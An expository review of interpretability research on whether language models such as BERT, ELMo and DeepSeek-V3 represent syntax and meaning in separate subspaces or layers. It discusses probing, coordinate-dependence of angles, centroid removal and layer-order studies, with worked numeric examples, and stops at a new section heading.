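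A property can also be found in dimensions that a probe did not select. When Limisiewicz and Mareček deleted a random quarter of the dimensions from separately trained probes, the correlation fell only from 0.805 to 0.768 for WordNet and from 0.842 to 0.800 for dependency trees. When they penalized large scaling factors in another experiment, the dependency-distance probe used 76 dimensions instead of 189, and its correlation was still 0.835. Much of the information is evidently redundant, and a dimension may get a scaling factor of zero because others already supply the same information. To find out whether the WordNet dimensions contain syntax, one would have to train a new syntax probe on those dimensions alone.

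They may well contain some, because orthogonal components can be correlated. Suppose again that the first number in a noun's vector shows whether it refers to a living thing, with 1 for living things and −1 for everything else, and the second is 1 for subjects and −1 for objects. In an invented sample of 100 nouns, the counts are:

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 40 | 10 |
| Anything else | 10 | 40 |

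The two axes are at right angles, and an orthogonal probe would find no shared dimension. But the correlation between the two numbers is 0.6, because they agree for 80 nouns and disagree for 20. A probe given only the first number could correctly predict the grammatical role of 80 of the 100 nouns, compared with 50 by chance.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also allow that the dimensions for syntax and word meaning might overlap if one measured them with other annotations.

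### Angles depend on the coordinates

Two directions that are perpendicular in one coordinate system may not be in another. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not determine which coordinates to use for the vectors at a model's output. To predict the next word, a language model computes the dot product of a context vector with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and training depends only on the resulting probabilities. One can apply any invertible matrix to all the word vectors and undo its effect on the dot products by applying the inverse of its transpose to the context vectors. This can change the angles between word vectors without changing any prediction.

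An example with two words shows this. The matrix here keeps (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1):

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of word 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector of word 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Context vector | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Score of word 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of word 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle between the words | 90° | 45° |

The two versions make the same predictions, so the model's behaviour cannot show whether the word vectors are "really" perpendicular.

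This argument does not apply directly to the BERT results, because they concern vectors in the middle of the network and Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) examine where coordinates inside a model can be changed in this way. They find this freedom in queries and keys, the vectors an attention head compares to determine how much one word should draw on another. Changing coordinates there does not alter the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it is no reason to reject angles between those vectors. Yao and colleagues add, however, that angles measured in one trained model may be specific to that model. Researchers would have to show that the angles are stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

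They also list which properties survive any invertible change of coordinates. Angles do not, so the more informative claim that the subspaces for meaning and structure are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates. The number of dimensions that two subspaces share does survive, so one could make the weaker claim that these subspaces have no direction in common. But that claim is nearly empty, because it is true of almost any two subspaces of 126 and 131 dimensions in a space of 1,024, where their dimensions add up to far less than the total.

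Park and colleagues' work suggests a way around this problem. They distinguish the direction in which a vector moves when a property changes from the weights used to read that property off the vector. If the dot product of one property's direction with another property's weights is zero, changing the first property does not affect the reading of the second. Like the scores in the table, this dot product is the same in any coordinates.

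The earlier example with directions 45 degrees apart passes this test. The weights that read the role of "bank" are (0, 1), and their dot product with the sense direction, (1, 0), is 0. The weights that read the sense are (1, −1), and their dot product with the role direction, (1, 1), is also 0.

Park and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the output vectors of LLaMA-2. Moving the context vector from "male" towards "female" made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not change the odds of "King" with a capital letter relative to "king". The BERT studies only compared the weights of one probe with those of another.

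### Right angles by default

Park and colleagues also proposed choosing coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. Language and gender are such a pair, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They estimated suitable coordinates by whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors of the vocabulary vary equally in all directions. The inner product of two directions x and y is then

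xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

They tested this on 27 contrasts in LLaMA-2, some grammatical ("album" and "albums", "accept" and "accepts") and others of meaning ("actor" and "actress", "Austria" and "Vienna"). The directions for most pairs of contrasts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related contrasts, such as different verb forms, were not. This gives limited support for separate directions of meaning and structure, because the grammatical contrasts involve word forms rather than syntax trees, and the test used fixed output vectors for words rather than contextual representations.

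Ordinary angles, measured without whitening, gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2 but failed to reflect meaning in Gemma-2B. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a reason they sometimes work. Its analysis of a simplified model indicates that gradient descent, the usual training method, can make independent concepts almost orthogonal even though the training objective does not require it. If this also happens in real models, ordinary angles are less arbitrary than the two-word example suggests.

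Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that nearly right angles should be expected by chance. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, this is about 0.03, so roughly two thirds of random pairs are within 2 degrees of a right angle.

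Their main target was a follow-up by Park and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and related their geometry to the hierarchy of categories. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". They found the same orthogonality, and found it again when they replaced the trained word vectors with random ones. The vectors for joy and sadness were also roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

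Whitening makes this more likely. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented set of categories would show the predicted pattern. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but the effect still approximately holds.

This is a strong objection to treating a nearly right angle as evidence by itself. It applies to the singular-value test, which had no random baseline. It does not explain the orthogonal probe's result, because Limisiewicz and Mareček did not whiten the vectors and found zero shared dimensions, well below the 16 expected at random.

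### Perpendicular vectors with the same structure

Angles between whole vectors can be misleading for a different reason. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) uses BERT and three related models to represent the same sentence in three ways: as the average of its word vectors, as the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and as the vector of a random token. If cosine similarity tracked linguistic content, the average and the special token's vector should have been close, since both represent the full sentence.

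In Electra, one of the four models, two of the three vectors were almost orthogonal, yet linear probes on them did about equally well on average in tests of word forms, syntax and meaning. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but probes on them scored very differently on the same tests.

Nastase and Merlo then checked whether the nearly orthogonal vectors encoded structure differently. They trained a small network to recognize sentences with the same sequence of noun, verb and prepositional phrases, including whether each phrase was singular or plural. In BERT and Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the other two, so all three kinds seem to encode this structure in the same way.

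For example, suppose each vector has three numbers and only the third contains structure. Then (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have the same structure but a cosine of about 0.01, while (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have opposite structures but a cosine of 0.98. In both cases, large components unrelated to structure determine the angle.

This does not contradict the orthogonal probe's results, because that probe selects the relevant components before comparing them. But it does mean similarities between full sentence vectors are poor evidence for or against separate subspaces. The phrase-structure test covered only 14 patterns in artificial sentences and failed on DeBERTa. The network was also more complex than a linear map, so a shared code need not be a shared linear subspace.

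### Shared directions within syntax

Coenen and colleagues' conjecture can also be read more broadly, to include separate subspaces for different kinds of syntactic information. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, found evidence against such a neat division. They trained probes on RoBERTa to predict a word's part of speech and the type of its grammatical relation. They then averaged the vectors a probe had assigned to one category, subtracted this average from the vectors of another category, and ran the same probe again.

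If two categories have perpendicular directions, subtracting one category's centroid should have little effect on a probe's accuracy for the other. Suppose a probe recognizes verbs by the first number in a vector, and a verb's vector is (4, 0). Subtracting a centroid of (0, 4) for auxiliaries such as "has" leaves the first number at 4. If the auxiliary centroid is instead (2, 3), the first number falls to 2, and the probe may no longer recognize the verb.

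In RoBERTa, subtracting the auxiliary centroid lowered accuracy on verbs by 53% of its original value. Subtracting the verb centroid from auxiliaries lowered it by only 11%, and subtracting the centroid for determiners such as "the" from nouns lowered it by 2%. Subtracting the centroid for a part of speech also affected accuracy on relations. Subtracting the adverb centroid reduced accuracy on adverbial modifiers by 97%, as expected, since most words in that relation are adverbs. Prepositions and the relation that marks them affected each other, with drops of 55% and 84%.

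Some of this sharing extends across languages. In XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, subtracting the English centroid for a part of speech lowered accuracy on the same part of speech in Italian by about 70% on average. Other effects were specific to one language. Subtracting the pronoun centroid cut accuracy on subjects by 56% in English, but by only 5% in Italian and 2% in Greek.

Subtracting random vectors made little difference, so not just any disturbance causes the harm. But a centroid also contains whatever all the word vectors have in common, and subtracting random vectors doesn't test the effect of removing that. Subtracting the determiner centroid had only a small effect on nouns, which suggests that the common part isn't the whole explanation, though the subtraction did affect several other categories. Starace and colleagues point out that a small drop doesn't prove that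 two categories are encoded independently.

The researchers compared syntactic categories only with each other, which is the main limit on what their results show about meaning and structure. The results therefore do not contradict the separation of WordNet categories from dependency trees, but they make it less likely that the vectors have a separate part for each linguistic property. The researchers suggest extending the method to tasks such as choosing a word's sense, where knowing the part of speech is likely to help. Acevedo and colleagues later used centroids to compare syntax with sentence meaning directly in DeepSeek-V3.

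## Can one be removed while the other is kept?

Even if meaning and structure are encoded in perpendicular directions, removing one may harm the other. A direct test of whether they are separable in this sense is to delete one from the vectors and measure how much of the other survives. The result depends on whether the deletion actually removes the property and on how researchers measure what is left.

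### A filter that keeps structure

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to discard word meaning and keep structure without using syntax trees. A model's vectors for "syrup" in two of their example sentences, "Maple syrup is delicious" and "John loves maple syrup", tend to be close together because the word is the same. They wanted a function that would instead place "syrup" in the first sentence near "networks" in "Neural networks are interesting", since both are subjects.

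To train this function, they needed groups of sentences with the same structure and different words. They took 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used BERT to produce six variants of each:

1. Mask a content word and let BERT predict what could stand in its place.
2. Pick one of BERT's 30 best predictions at random, keeping the part of speech the same.
3. Move on to the next content word and predict it from the sentence as it now stands.

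BERT's replacements turned "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" into "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". Each replacement depends on the earlier ones, so the variants drift from the original meaning, sometimes into nonsense such as "ball phase is an exploration of a basalt basalt influenced by creep". Nonsense is harmless if the sentence keeps its structure, but BERT's replacements may not preserve it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may swap verbs like "wanted" and "seemed", which Kennedy's experiments treat as having different structures.

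The filter is a single linear map f from ELMo's two contextual layers, 2,048 numbers in all, to 75 numbers. ELMo itself stays as it was. Training compares pairs of words, and represents the relation between two words x and y as f(x) − f(y). The anchor A is a pair from one sentence, the positive example P is the pair in the same positions in a variant of that sentence, and the negative example N is a pair from an unrelated sentence. Training minimises

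e^d(A,P) / (e^d(A,P) + e^d(A,N))

where d is 1 minus the cosine. If both pairs are equally far from the anchor, the result is 0.5. If the positive pair is at a distance of 0.2 and the negative pair at 0.6, it is 0.40. The negative example is always the most similar wrong pair in a batch of 500, so it may well contain the same words as the anchor. The filter can then succeed only by giving those words less weight.

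Ravfogel and colleagues tested the filter on 400,000 content words from other Wikipedia sentences. They looked up each word's nearest neighbour and used automatic parsers to check what the two had in common. As a control, they trained a second filter on vectors from an untrained ELMo. In the table, a word's phrase path is the sequence of phrases that contain it. In "They saw the moon with the telescope", for example, "telescope" is in a noun phrase, inside a prepositional phrase, inside a verb phrase.

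| Nearest neighbour | No filter | Filter | Filter from untrained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same word | 73.6% | 28.4% | 68.0% |
| Has the same grammatical function | 58.0% | 69.9% | 46.1% |
| Has a head with the same function | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.0% |
| Has the same complete phrase path | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.2% |
| Depth in the tree (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The control filter was worse than no filter on every measure of structure, so the improvement comes from something ELMo learned in training, not from the triplets or the reduction to 75 numbers alone. Results for BERT were similar. The share of identical words fell from 82.9% to 31.9%, and the share with the same function rose from 54.9% to 68.1%.

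Part of the unfiltered vectors' score also comes from word identity, because many words usually have the same function. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the parts of speech with the most varied functions, the unfiltered score fell from 58.0% to 50.9%, while the filtered score fell only from 69.9% to 67.1%. In one example, the nearest neighbour of "director" in a sentence beginning "the mint's director at the time" was another "director" before filtering and "mother" in "jetley's mother" afterwards. Both "director" and "mother" follow a possessive at the start of a sentence.

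The filter makes structure more prominent but does not completely remove word identity, since more than a quarter of the nearest neighbours are still the same word. A nearest-neighbour test also reflects only the largest differences between vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train a new probe to look for word meaning in the 75 numbers, and they did not build the opposite filter, which would discard structure and keep meaning.

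If the 75 numbers contain mostly structure, a parser should learn from them with few examples. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the same parser on different inputs. The table shows the percentage of words for which it found both the right head and type of relation.

| Input to the parser | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 52 | 64 | 75 | 82 |
| ELMo, 75 directions of greatest variation | 55 | 65 | 73 | 79 |
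| ELMo, reduction learned by the parser | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| Correct parts of speech only | 60 | 65 | 71 | 75 |
| ELMo after the filter | 61 | 70 | 76 | 83 |

The filter's lead over plain ELMo shrinks from nine points to one as the training set grows. This is expected if the filter removes irrelevant information that a parser would otherwise have to learn to ignore. But with 50 sentences, parts of speech alone do almost as well as the filter. Because the variants preserved parts of speech by design, much of the filter's advantage with little training data may come from word category rather than from how words connect. With 100 sentences, the filter is five points ahead of parts of speech, which is better evidence that it also keeps grammatical relations.

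### Encoders trained to separate the two

Other researchers built the separation into a model from the start. *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that gives each sentence one vector for meaning and another for syntax. During training, the model had to reconstruct a sentence from its own syntax vector and the meaning vector of a paraphrase. In the best version, similarity between meaning vectors correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of similar meaning, compared with 0.11 for syntax vectors. Chen and colleagues do not claim that meaning and syntax can be entirely separated.

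Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces*, noted that a vector recording only which words a sentence contains may be enough to reconstruct it, because a model can learn to put words in a plausible order. They therefore penalised the model during training when either the semantic or the syntactic vector alone was enough to reconstruct the sentence. The resulting model could combine the structure of "There is an apple on the table" with the meaning of "The airplane is in the sky" to write "There is a airplane in the sky".

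A third model, ParaBART, illustrates why removal needs independent checks. In *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*, Huang, Huang and Chang (2021) trained the model's meaning vector so that an opposing classifier could not predict the sentence's syntax from it. The average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for ordinary BART vectors. New probes trained on the meaning vectors identified the main phrases of a sentence with 67.2% accuracy, down from 80.1% for BART, and detected swapped words with 72.4% accuracy, down from 90.5%. The meaning vectors contained less syntax than BART's, but the new probes could still detect a considerable amount.

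These models show that training can partly separate meaning from structure, but they are not evidence that a language model trained only to predict words does the same.

### Syntax and meaning centroids

Averaging is a simpler way to isolate a property in an ordinary language model. *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) treats a sentence's vector as s + z, where s depends on the sentence's structure and z on everything else. Averaging the vectors of k sentences with the same structure preserves s. If the z parts are independent and have a mean of zero, they largely cancel out, leaving about 1/√k of their usual length, or about 32% for ten sentences.

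Caucheteux and colleagues averaged GPT-2's vectors over ten artificial sentences for each real one. A linear model could predict parts of speech and depth in the syntax tree from these averages, but not word frequency or the semantic category of content words. They defined meaning as whatever the average left out, a definition they call coarse because it also includes properties such as style and emotional tone.

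Acevedo and colleagues applied this idea to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, but computed a separate centroid for meaning. They started with 2,098 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, covering 96 part-of-speech patterns. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same pattern but an unrelated meaning, as in "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Twins shared only about 10% of their words on average.

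The syntax centroid S of a sentence is the average vector of the twins that share its pattern. The meaning centroid T is the average vector of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average includes the sentence itself, and T also leaves out its English paraphrase, so that removing a centroid does not trivially delete part of the vector used for comparison.

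To remove syntax from a sentence vector X, Acevedo and colleagues subtract its projection onto S:

X − (X · S / ‖S‖²) S

Li and Kim applied the same operation to the grammaticality direction. Replacing S with T removes the meaning component instead.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler, but it can create similarity where there was none. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but subtracting (0, 0, 2) from both gives (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), whose cosine is 0.8. Acevedo and colleagues saw this effect when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both a sentence and its paraphrase. Subtracting only each vector's projection onto the centroid avoids the problem, because in this example both projections are zero and the vectors stay perpendicular.

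The two centroids don't separate meaning from structure perfectly. Translations into related languages often keep some of the English word order, so T may contain structure. S may contain meaning, because sentences with the same pattern can share more than structure. For example, one pattern requires a pronoun followed by a modal verb such as "can", "should" or "will", so all its sentences are about what someone can, should or will do, whatever their topics.

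### Which sentences stay close together

The main measure compares neighbourhoods. For each original sentence, Acevedo and colleagues find the nearest other original. They then check how highly the twin of that neighbour ranks among the neighbours of the sentence's own twin. If r is the average rank in both directions and N the number of sentences, the similarity is

1 − 2r / N

With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300, and a similarity of 0 means about 1,000, the same as for randomly paired sentences. Twins have unrelated meanings, so their neighbourhoods match only to the extent that structure determines which sentences are close.

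Syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end. It was lower, but still above 0.4, when they averaged the vectors, which discards word order. Similarity between paraphrases, by contrast, was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging increased this similarity, presumably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

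Removing a sentence's own centroid greatly reduced the similarity it was meant to affect. The controls removed the centroid of a randomly chosen pattern or an unrelated sentence. For meaning, this had a smaller effect than removing the sentence's own. The same was true for syntax with averaged vectors, but with joined vectors it was clear only in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, even unrelated syntax centroids reduced similarity considerably, which Acevedo and colleagues do not explain. Perhaps the vectors share a large component, so removing any centroid disturbs them. The paper describes subtracting the average of all sentences before the probe tests, but not before this comparison.

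Removing meaning centroids left syntactic similarity largely intact, and removing unrelated meaning centroids had about the same small effect. But removing syntax centroids clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and lowered it more than removing unrelated syntax centroids did. This drop was still much smaller than the one caused by removing meaning centroids.

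Acevedo and colleagues suggest that two sentences with the same grammatical structure still share it after their meaning is removed, but that removing the structure may also remove information on which meaning depends, such as which noun comes before the verb. They consider this asymmetry compatible with the autonomy of syntax.

Acevedo and colleagues' test of syntax after removing meaning is weaker than it appears. They translated only the original sentences, not their twins, so they removed the original's meaning direction from both members of each pair and left the twin's own meaning in place.

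### Probes after removal

Acevedo and colleagues also measured each property with a simple test. For syntax, they used a linear classifier to identify which of the 96 patterns a sentence has. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. For meaning, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to the sentence and counted how often the right one was in the top three. The table gives the best score at any layer for DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models.

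| Component removed | DeepSeek-V3, syntax | DeepSeek-V3, recall at 3 | Qwen2-7B, syntax | Qwen2-7B, recall at 3 | Gemma3-12B, syntax | Gemma3-12B, recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Own meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Own syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
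| Unrelated syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

On these tests, either meaning or syntax could be removed while the other was kept. In all three models, removing meaning lowered paraphrase recall and left syntax accuracy unchanged. Removing syntax nearly or completely eliminated the syntax classifier's accuracy and slightly raised paraphrase recall.

However, Acevedo and colleagues trained the syntax classifier only once, on the intact vectors of the twins, and then tested it on the original sentences with and without removal. This does not weaken the result after removing meaning, because a classifier that still scores 0.85 without retraining shows that the pattern is as easy to read as before.

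The drop to 0.10 is harder to interpret, because a classifier could fail even if the pattern were still easy to recover. Suppose two patterns have the centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a classifier trained on intact vectors chooses the pattern with the larger number. It correctly assigns the sentence (1, 0.2) to the first pattern. Removing the sentence's own centroid leaves (0, 0.2), so the classifier now chooses the second. It would get every such sentence wrong, but the number for the correct pattern would always be zero, so a new probe could identify the pattern without error by detecting the zero. That probe might have to be more complex than a linear one.

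This can happen because the procedure uses the correct answer to decide which direction to delete. The low score therefore shows that the old classifier relied on the centroid directions, but the vectors may still contain the pattern. Checking whether they do would require training new probes on the altered vectors, as Huang and colleagues did with ParaBART.

Retraining is not an issue for the recall test, which involves no training. But recall after removing meaning is 0.66, hundreds of times the chance level of about 3 in 2,000, so either the removal was incomplete or the test measures more than meaning. A sentence and its paraphrase could share up to 65% of their words, and these shared words may account for many of the remaining matches. The best layer can also differ from row to row, which could hide a larger loss in the middle layers. Each score comes from a single run, so small changes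 such as the rise from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2 mean little by themselves.

### Why the two measures disagree

Removing syntax harms meaning on the neighbourhood measure but helps slightly on the recall test. The recall test compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase, whereas the neighbourhood measure compares the relations among the original sentences with the relations among their paraphrases.

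The same removal can have opposite effects, as this invented example shows. The first number in each vector stands for meaning and the second for structure. Sentences A and B are active and have passive paraphrases, while C is passive and has an active paraphrase. As Acevedo and colleagues describe it, the removal applies only to the original sentences.

| Sentence | Original | Paraphrase | Original without structure |
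|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | (3, 0) |
| C | (2, −2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

Before the removal, none of the three originals is closest to its own paraphrase. A is a distance of 4 from its own paraphrase but only 2 from C's, which has the same structure as A. After the removal, each original is closest to its own paraphrase.

The neighbourhoods, by contrast, match less well after the removal. Before it, A's nearest neighbour among the originals is B, and the nearest neighbour of A's paraphrase is B's paraphrase. The neighbours of B and C match in the same way. After the removal, C is the nearest original to both A and B, but the neighbours among the paraphrases stay the same. Only C's neighbour still matches, although the first number in every vector is unchanged.

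This could happen in the real data if sentences with the same pattern tend to have paraphrases with similar patterns. The neighbourhood measure would then be counting some structural similarity as similarity of meaning, so removing syntax would seem to harm meaning more than it does. Acevedo and colleagues have not tested this. Their explanation is that removing syntax also removes part of the meaning. That could account for the rest of the apparent harm, but it doesn't explain why recall rises.

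### The angle cannot explain an asymmetry

One might expect the asymmetry to come from the angle between the two centroids. But projection affects two single directions equally. Let S = (1, 0) be the syntax direction and T = (0.6, 0.8) the meaning direction, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. A sentence with two units of syntax and one of meaning has the vector

X = 2S + T = (2.6, 0.8)

Removing S leaves (0, 0.8). The syntax contribution is gone, and the meaning contribution has shrunk from a length of 1 to 0.8. Since X · T = 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, removing T means subtracting 2.2T = (1.32, 1.76) from X. This leaves (1.28, −0.96), so the syntax contribution has also shrunk to 80% of its length, from 2 to 1.6.

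Removing either direction leaves the contribution along the other with √(1 − c²) of its length, where c is the cosine between the two directions. After Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the overall average, the cosine between a sentence's two centroids in DeepSeek-V3 averaged only about 0.1. At that cosine, each contribution would keep 99.5% of its length.

An asymmetry must therefore have another source. If the syntax centroids contain some meaning, as in the pattern with modal verbs, removing them would remove that meaning too. An equal percentage loss could also harm the weaker property more if noise already makes it hard to detect. Ranking also depends on many sentences at once, so a sentence's syntax direction could overlap with differences in meaning that its own meaning centroid doesn't capture. Finally, the neighbourhood measure itself may produce the asymmetry, as in the example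 with A, B and C.

### What the centroids leave unexplained

Acevedo and colleagues also calculated how much of each vector's squared length lies along its two centroids. The syntax share was larger in the initial layers and the meaning share in the middle ones. Joining the token vectors favoured syntax, and averaging them favoured meaning. In the middle layers, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length, and the rest lay in other directions.

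The remainder may still contain both meaning and structure. Each sentence has only one direction for meaning and one for structure, so details that vary among sentences with the same pattern, or that translations do not preserve, count as unexplained. Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably captures only part of syntax and meaning, and suggest that sentence vectors also contain much information that is not strictly linguistic. The length of a component is not a reliable measure of its importance, since even a short one may determine a prediction.

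Acevedo and colleagues repeated the calculation on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training to see how these shares develop. The syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training. The meaning share built up later, mainly in the middle layers. After 512 training steps, the syntax share rose sharply and was distributed across layers differently than in the finished model. Acevedo and colleagues have no explanation for this yet.

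The late rise in meaning may partly reflect how Acevedo and colleagues measured it. The meaning centroids come from translations, and Pythia's developers did not design the model for the languages involved. It might therefore represent the meaning of English sentences before it learns to represent their translations similarly. Acevedo and colleagues think the training data contained enough foreign text to give a signal, but this does not rule out a delay.

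The shares also depend on whether any overlap between the centroids is counted as meaning or as syntax. Acevedo and colleagues counted it as meaning in DeepSeek-V3 and as syntax in Pythia. For the vector (2.6, 0.8), counting the overlap as meaning gives 65% meaning and 35% syntax, while counting it as syntax gives 9% and 91%. The choice matters much less when the centroids are nearly perpendicular, as they are in DeepSeek-V3.

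### One pair of subspaces for all sentences

The centroid method deletes a different direction for each pattern or meaning, and choosing the direction requires knowing the sentence's pattern or translations. It therefore does not identify one subspace for syntax and one for meaning that work for every sentence. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such subspaces. They multiply a model's vector by a matrix Q and divide the result into a syntax block, a meaning block and a remainder. Training makes the meaning blocks of paraphrases similar, and the syntax blocks of sentences that share a template but use different words similar.

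They compare three kinds of matrix. The most restricted only reorders the model's neurons, which are the individual numbers in its vectors. The next can rotate the vectors, and the most flexible can apply any invertible linear map within a limit on distortion. In the rotated version of the "bank" example, reordering the two numbers would not separate sense from role, but a rotation would.

Saha and colleagues report that language models represent syntax and meaning in separate subspaces, although the same neurons contribute to both. Their method transforms the vector and assigns syntax and meaning to different blocks of coordinates, so the blocks are separate by design. The evidence comes from checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each block have the intended property. Like the nearest-neighbour test of Ravfogel and colleagues, this shows which property mainly determines the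 distances, but a block could still contain weaker information about the other property.

Saha and colleagues used a stricter test on small recurrent networks trained to perform several tasks. They deleted one task's subspace while the network was running and measured the network's accuracy on that task and on another. In some networks, deleting rotated subspaces separated the tasks, but deleting selected neurons did not. For language models, they used retrieval instead because no single score measures how well such a model performs.

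## Do they appear in different layers and at different times in training?

A word gets a new vector at every layer, so a model could also separate meaning and structure by depth. The best-known claim of this kind comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). The classical pipeline in older natural language processing (NLP) programs labelled parts of speech first, then built a syntax tree, and worked out meaning last. Tenney and colleagues found a similar order in BERT's layers.

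### Locating a task in the layers

Tenney and colleagues trained probes of the same design for several labelling tasks. Each probe takes the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For example, in "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", one probe labels "Pierre Vinken" as a person, and another labels the relation between "join" and "the board".

They located each task in two ways. In the first, a probe gets a weighted average of the vectors from all layers and learns the weights together with the task. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted the same way. If BERT-large's layers, from the context-free layer 0 to layer 24, were weighted equally, the centre of gravity would be 12. A value near 12 can therefore mean that the probe draws on every layer, so they also measured how far the weights were from equal.

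In the second, they trained a series of probes. The first uses only layer 0, the next uses layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, the task's expected layer is

Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose a three-layer model scores 60% with layer 0 alone, then 80%, 85% and 90% as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 20, 5 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 30 = 1.5. The calculation leaves out the initial 60% because layer 0 uses no context. The expected layer therefore shows where context improves the score, and it can be high even for a property that is easy to read from layer 0.

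Across the layers, parts of speech came first, then syntax, then named entities (people, places and organisations), then semantic roles (who does what to whom), and then coreference (which words refer to the same person or thing). Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes settled on the semantic role of "toronto" by layer 2 or 3, but its label changed from a place to an organisation only in layers 3 to 7.

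Without capitals, the news outlet's name in "china today blacked out a cnn interview" looks like a country and a date. The part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions, which a strict pipeline could not do.

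### The effect of distance

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these findings but disputed the interpretation. They point out that tasks differ in context length, the distance between the first and last word a probe must consider. A name is usually a few adjacent words, whereas a pronoun may refer to something twenty words earlier. In BERT-base, the expected layer rose with context length for coreference, semantic roles, syntactic links and one other task that relates two stretches of text. A task may therefore seem to belong to a later layer only because its examples have longer contexts.

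The order of two tasks can reverse when their examples differ in context length. Slobodkin and colleagues found that syntactic links had a lower expected layer than names at every range of context lengths. But links with a context length of at least 9 had a higher expected layer than names with a context length of 3 to 5. The invented figures below show how a mixture of lengths can produce this reversal, assuming that the layers add equally to the scores on short and long examples.

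| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of long examples | Expected layer, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic links | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Names | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

The links come one layer earlier than the names at both lengths, but about one layer later overall.

When Slobodkin and colleagues gave pairs of tasks the same mix of context lengths, the gap between one pair grew by 1.24 layers, to more than 50 times its original size, while the gap between another pair shrank by 86%. They could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing the mix for each task freely.

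Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, however, so context length does not make every order possible. For links and names, controlling for context length supports the classical order, with syntax first. The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that the difference between structure and meaning causes the order than against the claim that tasks differ in depth.

### Later tests of the pipeline

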